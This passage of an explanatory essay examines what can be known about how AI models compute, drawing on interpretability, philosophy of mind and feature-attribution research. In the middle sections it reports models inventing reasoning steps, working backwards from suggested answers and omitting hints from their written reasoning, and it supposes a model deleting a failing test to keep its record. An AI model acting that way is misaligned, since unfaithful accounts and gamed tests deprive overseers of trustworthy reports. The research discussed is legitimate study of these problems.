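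Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list and two counted, and each was built into 100 networks with different designs and weights. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and only 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score also reflected how different the algorithms were. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so they would have looked almost identical if judged only by their answers.

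They then compared two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier researchers had found that the GPT-2 models share one circuit for this task and that Pythia models of all sizes share a different one. Congruity was consistent with this, averaging 0.13 between the families and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. Two pairs of models from different families were more alike than expected, and Sun and Toneva can't fully explain why.

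The low score between the GPT-2 and Pythia families is weaker evidence than the result for sorting and counting. The two families also differ in design and training data, which could make their representations different even where their algorithms match. The earlier networks answer part of this objection, because those with the same algorithm had high congruity despite their different designs. But Sun and Toneva had built all of those networks to follow a known procedure. The test also requires that someone has already found a circuit for the task. If the model has other circuits for the task, the changes meant to be harmless might damage one of them.

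In principle, the test could show whether two language models add by the same method before anyone has worked out what method either one uses. To apply it to people, neuroscientists would need to know which brain circuit does the task and have a way to alter everything outside that circuit. They can't do either for a task such as addition.

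## What can be concluded about a model from its behaviour alone?

Most people who use a leading AI model can't access its internal states, so they can't swap neurons or compare representations. A company that wants a model to process invoices can send it some, check the results and ask the model how it got them. The conclusions the company can justify from this depend partly on how much it assumes the model has in common with a human bookkeeper.

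### Imagining being in the model's place

In the 1980s, philosophers including Robert Gordon, Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman argued that people often predict one another by simulation. They imagine being in the other person's situation, notice what they would feel or decide, and expect the other person to do the same. In an example Goldman took from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, two travellers reach the airport half an hour after their flights were due to leave. One learns that his flight left on time, the other that his left only five minutes ago. Of the people who heard this story, 96% thought the second man would be more upset, though few of them can have had a theory of disappointment from which to predict this.

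If a model shares its architecture with people, the same method should work on the model, even for an observer who knows nothing about that architecture. But the model would have to share people's learned algorithms as well as their learning rule. The observer also has to imagine the right inputs. People counting letters see each letter, whereas a language model receives tokens, which often contain several letters. Nobody who imagined counting letters would have predicted that GPT-4 would do so much better when the answer was 30 than when it was 29.

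Simulation also fails between people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) described shoppers who were asked to pick the best of four pairs of stockings arranged in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Someone who only imagined making the choice would presumably miss the effect too, despite having the same kind of mind as the shoppers.

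Methods from psychology don't require a model to share our architecture, because patterns of error are informative about any system. A shared architecture would let the observer interpret the results as she would for a person. For example, people who can pass a bookkeeping exam can usually also spot an invoice for something their company would never buy. The exam doesn't test this second ability, so a model might pass it and still pay the invoice.

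*Making sense of transformer success* (2025) argues that researchers already explain language models in the ways that cognitive scientists explain people. One of these is functional analysis, which breaks an ability down into simpler ones, such as keeping track of who has what in a story. That seems true of the research, but the same kind of explanation can fit two systems with different parts.

### The intentional stance

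Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is a way to predict a system's behaviour without assuming that it shares any mechanism with the observer. *The Intentional Stance* (1987) distinguishes it from two other ways of making predictions. An observer taking the physical stance uses the laws of physics. An observer taking the design stance expects the system to do what its designers meant it to do, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring. An observer taking the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent. She works out what it ought to believe, given what it has encountered, and what it ought to want, then expects it to do whatever would best serve those wants if those beliefs were true.

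A chess player can take the intentional stance toward a program without knowing whether it searches millions of moves or matches the position to a stored pattern. If the program can take her queen without giving anything up, she expects it to. The same reasoning works fairly well for a language model that repairs software, which will probably open the file named in the error message before it changes anything.

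Dennett added that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in detail really does have beliefs. A standard objection is Ned Block's imaginary conversation machine, which looks up its replies in a table. The strategy would predict those replies just as well, although nothing inside the machine resembles thinking. Dennett's defenders answer that the table would not fit in the universe. That rules out Block's machine, but both of the imaginary adders would fit in a watch, and the strategy predicts that either one will answer 95.

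Other critics accused Dennett of treating beliefs as convenient fictions. In *Real Patterns* (1991) he replied that a pattern is real if it allows predictions from far less information than a full description would need. He accepted that two observers might find different patterns in the same behaviour, with no further fact to decide between them. An observer who is content with this can predict a model's behaviour from its apparent beliefs and goals, but leaves aside whether the model reasons as people do.

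Stephen Stich objected to Dennett's intentional stance, which assumes rationality, on the grounds that people are often irrational. He described a boy at a lemonade stand who charges 12 cents a glass, takes a quarter and gives 11 cents in change. A rational boy who could subtract would have given 13. Dennett accepted that the intentional stance can't explain such a mistake, and that we have to take the design stance and ask how the boy subtracts. This matters for comparing people with models because errors often distinguish mechanisms best, and the intentional stance is least useful for explaining them.

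### Predictions outside the tested range

A model's behaviour alone can support predictions about cases similar to those already tested. If a model has processed 10,000 invoices correctly, it will probably process the next one correctly, provided that it resembles the others. Centaur, a model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments, shows that prediction can succeed without a settled account of the mechanism.

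An AI's behaviour is harder to predict in new situations. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) works out what an observer can guarantee about it. She assumes that the AI has an internal model of the world that agrees with the data. Usually several internal models do, and they can lead to different decisions once the environment changes. She can rule out a decision only if some alternative would look better to the AI under every internal model that fits the data. The AI's behaviour is weakly predictable if she can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if she can rule out all but one.

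Suppose an AI has always recommended an umbrella when a barometer's needle pointed to "rain" and a sun hat when it pointed to "fair". One July morning, someone jams the needle at "rain" and tells the AI. An observer can rule out snow boots, because no internal model that fits the AI's record would favour them. But she can't tell whether the AI will recommend an umbrella, because its past advice doesn't show whether it thinks a jammed needle is still informative. Its behaviour is therefore weakly but not strongly predictable. If she assumes that the AI understands barometers as people do, she will expect it to ignore the needle. She may well be right, but her expectation comes from that assumption, not from the AI's record.

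### Shared architecture as a prior

Bayes' rule shows the role of this assumption. Suppose an observer wants to know whether a model adds by carrying digits or by combining an estimate with an exact last digit. Based on the argument for a shared architecture, she gives carrying a probability of 0.7 and estimating 0.3. All the numbers in this calculation are illustrative.

She gives the model a thousand sums, and it gets them all right. If each method had a 90% chance of doing so, the probability that the model carries is now (0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.9), which is still 0.7. A million correct sums would also leave it at 0.7, as long as both methods were equally likely to produce them.

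She then tries sums that are hard enough for the model to make mistakes. She puts the probability that errors would rise with the number of carries at 0.8 if the model carries and 0.2 if it estimates. If the errors do not rise:

P(carries | no rise) = (0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.14 / 0.38 ≈ 0.37

The table compares her with a second observer, who thinks that many mechanisms could fit and so starts at 0.3.

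| Probability of carrying | First observer | Second observer |
|---|---|---|
| Before any tests | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| After a thousand correct sums | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| If errors then rise with carries | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| If errors do not rise | 0.37 | 0.10 |

The argument for a shared architecture therefore affects an observer's prior, but she still has to revise her opinion when the evidence favours one mechanism. Each further independent test of the same quality would multiply or divide the odds by four, so the two observers would soon agree. If no behavioural test can distinguish the mechanisms, as with the parity checker and the four-state counter, they will never agree, and the first observer's confidence will come entirely from the argument she started with.

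A prior of 0.7 for carrying may also be too high. Many people who add 36 and 59 in their heads add 60 to 36 and subtract 1, so even an observer who was certain that the model added like a person would have to divide her confidence among several human methods. The calculation also considers only two methods, carrying and estimating. If the model uses a third method whose errors don't increase with the number of carries, the test will wrongly count in favour of estimating.

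### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds

Researchers have compared such guesses with the internal activity of one model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is the model behind the estimating adder. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) replaced many of the model's neurons with a more readable substitute made up of 30 million features, and traced which features influenced which others on a given prompt. They then suppressed or swapped features in the original model to check whether its output changed as they expected from the trace.

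The trace for 36 + 59 showed two parallel paths. In the first, a feature for adding a number near 57 fed into one for adding numbers near 36 and 60, which fed into one for sums near 92. In the second, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 fed into one that works like an entry in a memorised addition table, which fed into one for sums ending in 5. Together the two paths produced 95.

The team also traced how Claude reached 95 in the conversation where it claimed to have carried the 1, because it might have used a different method there than on the bare sum. They found the same features in both cases.

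The 6-and-9 feature was also active in text that didn't ask for a sum. In one text, the model had to predict the publication year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The answer was 1995, which is 36 more than 1959. When the researchers swapped this feature for one that adds numbers ending in 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Someone who tested only the model's arithmetic would have had no reason to suspect that it used the same feature to predict a journal's publication year.

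Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are among the successes. The substitute model copies the original model's attention patterns without explaining them. Other explanations might also fit, as they did in much smaller networks. Still, the swaps support the claim that the memorised-table feature contributes to the answer.

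### How accurate are models' reports about themselves?

Addition might be an unusually bad case, because textbooks are full of explanations for Claude to imitate. Anthropic also describes a case in which Claude's written steps, for finding the square root of 0.64, matched its internal activity, which included a step for the square root of 64. But when Claude needed the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, and the researchers found no trace of one. When they suggested an answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards and invented steps that led to it. All of these explanations were plausible, so a reader could not have told which one was accurate.

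Later in 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues measured something similar in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints to questions and looked for cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39%. This tests for omissions, and a model that leaves out the hint may still have used the other steps it wrote down, since each step becomes part of the input for the next. An explanation written after the answer can't have contributed to it in this way.

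Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) is more encouraging. He inserted the activity pattern for a concept into a model and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it almost never reported one when he had inserted nothing. The model can't have taken the answer from the prompt, which contained no clue. But inserting a concept makes a model more likely to mention it, so the best evidence comes from trials where the model reported something odd before it named the concept.

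Sharing an architecture with humans would not make a model's reports about itself trustworthy. The shoppers who explained their choice of stockings were sincere, but their reasons had nothing to do with the order of the row, which had influenced their choice. If models have human-like minds, we should expect them to make up reasons as people do. An observer can therefore use a model's account of itself as a source of hypotheses, but has to test them like any others.

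### Goals and mistakes

The same action can have different causes. A boy at a lemonade stand who gives two cents too little change may be unable to subtract, or he may have wanted the two cents. Similarly, a language model that deletes a failing software test instead of fixing the fault may have misunderstood its instructions, or it may be pursuing a perfect test record.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can never settle such questions. They describe a person's goals by a reward function R, which scores every action in every situation. A planner p turns the reward function into a policy π, which fixes what the person does in each situation, so π = p(R). The planner contains all the person's skill and all their biases. The observer sees only π, and many pairs of planner and reward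 function produce it. Four of them, in the boy's case, are:

- He wants to give the right change but subtracts badly.
- He wants nothing. His planner outputs the same behaviour whatever reward function it receives.
- He wants to give exactly the change he gives, and succeeds every time. His reward function is 1 for whatever he does and 0 for everything else.
- He wants the opposite of what the first boy wants, and his planner treats every goal as its opposite.

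The fourth pair works because the two reversals cancel out. If −p is the planner that does with R what p would do with −R, then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. The second pair can be adapted to any goals, because its planner ignores them. Watching more sales wouldn't help, since the pairs all predict the same thing for every sale. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who can already predict the person perfectly, but she still doesn't know what the person wants.

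Preferring the simplest explanation, the usual remedy, doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program, as Solomonoff did. Any full explanation has to contain enough information to generate the boy's behaviour, and the second and third explanations need little more than that. The fourth needs only a couple of minus signs more than the first. The first is probably longer than the second and third, because it has to separate what the boy wants from how he goes wrong in every situation, and human biases are intricate. For example, an irrelevant number can influence how much people will pay for chocolate more than how much they will pay for wine. The claim that the first explanation is longer is a conjecture, and the whole argument assumes a reasonable programming language.

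One reply is that the second and third explanations are short only because they rely on the first. If the boy's brain contains a goal and a faulty method of subtraction, the shortest program for his behaviour may well compute it from those two parts, and anyone who read the program could find them. Physicists face the same problem in principle, because "a law that produces these orbits from any starting point" also fits the planets, and nobody worries about it. This reply somewhat weakens the claim that simplicity is useless. But it requires brains to have goals as a separate part, which they may not, and nobody has the shortest program to read.

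Armstrong and Mindermann's answer is to add "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They point out that people judge one another's goals all the time and often agree, so people must already share such assumptions. An ordinary customer would check whether the boy's mistakes always favoured him, which is a sensible test only because she assumes that lemonade sellers like money. Dennett's intentional stance likewise relies on an assumption, that the agent is rational.

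A shared architecture would be very useful here. The customer is good at guessing what the boy wants because she has wanted similar things and made similar mistakes. If a model resembled people in both respects, the same kind of guessing would work on it. If it only writes like a person, such guesses may work in ordinary conversations but fail when it pursues a goal no person would have.

### Which inputs made the difference?

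Feature attribution methods answer a more modest question, which is how much each part of the input, or feature, contributed to a given output. They give each feature a score. A bank might use one to tell an applicant whether her income or her debts counted against her. Two popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, are "complete", which means the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its average output for a comparison group. They are also "linear", which means that if the model adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature gets the score it would have had on its own.

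Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that, for models as flexible as neural networks, no method with both properties is guaranteed to do better than guessing on questions such as whether a higher income would help. To see why, suppose two models score loan applicants between 0 and 1 using only their income, and the comparison group is one person who earns £20,000 and one who earns £60,000.

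| Income | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| £40,000 (the applicant) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| £60,000 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The average for the comparison group is 0.5 in both models, so a complete method must give the applicant's income a score of 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 in both. But if the models change smoothly between these points, a pay rise would help her with model A and hurt her with model B. The theorem extends this to models with many features. For any two ways the output might respond to small changes in a feature, there are models that respond in those ways but for which the method gives the feature the same score.

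The theorem concerns the worst case, so the scores might be more reliable on real networks. To check this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether the scores showed which direction to change a feature, and whether the model was sensitive to it at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods, which use only small changes around the example, sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images.

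They suggest deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. The bank can find out whether a pay rise would help by changing the income and running the model again. If a feature affects the output at only 1% of the possible test points, 300 random tests will find the effect about 95% of the time. Testing many features takes far more queries, and they estimate that checking whether ten pixels matter could take about 20,000.

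Others have proposed changing the methods. SHAP uses a formula from game theory that divides winnings among players. In *Beyond Shapley Values*, Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) doubt that the principles behind the formula are relevant to explaining a model. All the winnings have to go to somebody, but it isn't obvious that an explanation should be divided in the same way. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can fail even for very simple functions when the features are correlated, and scores groups of features instead.

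Correlated features cause problems even without SHAP's formula. Suppose that income and postcode are correlated, and that two equally accurate models each rely on a different one. If retraining replaces one model with the other, a faithful ranking of the features will change. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that under such conditions no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking that combines many models can be more stable, but it describes what such models tend to do, whereas the applicant wants to know about the one that turned her down.

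Srinivas, in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, suggests preventing the problem by training models to respond smoothly, because two models can agree on infinitely many predictions and still respond differently to small changes in input. A reader replied that the disagreements mostly concern inputs that nobody cares about. That may satisfy the bank, since no applicant has an income of minus a million pounds, but it may not satisfy an observer who wants to know the mechanism, because strange inputs are often where two mechanisms give different answers.

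### What each claim requires

"The model can add" could mean that it will get the next sum right, that it computes addition in general, or that it adds the way people do, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, shows why claims about algorithms are so hard to establish. He asks whether language models use representations of the things they write about or only look up memorised patterns. He counts an internal state as a representation of something if it carries information about that thing, the system can use the information, using it makes robust behaviour possible, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and about the printer's ink, but it represents only the streets to someone finding their way. An outside observer can check whether the behaviour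 is robust, but to establish the other three conditions, she generally has to find the state and change it.

The table sets out four kinds of claim, with addition as the example. "Function" means what the system computes, which is Marr's computational level.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What a shared architecture would add |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction:** it will get the next sum right | Success on similar sums; for unfamiliar ones, an assumption about what stays the same | A guess about untested cases, from what a person would do |
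| **Function:** it computes addition, not something that agrees with addition on the tests | Tests across the whole range, including long and unusual sums, or a known limit on the system's size | A reason to expect it to extend the pattern as people do |
| **Algorithm:** it carries digits | Errors that rival methods don't predict, then changes to internal states that have the effects carrying predicts | A higher prior for human methods, though people have several |
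| **Implementation:** these neurons hold the carry | Changes to those neurons, with comparisons against other neurons and untrained networks | Almost nothing, because the same algorithm can run on different parts |
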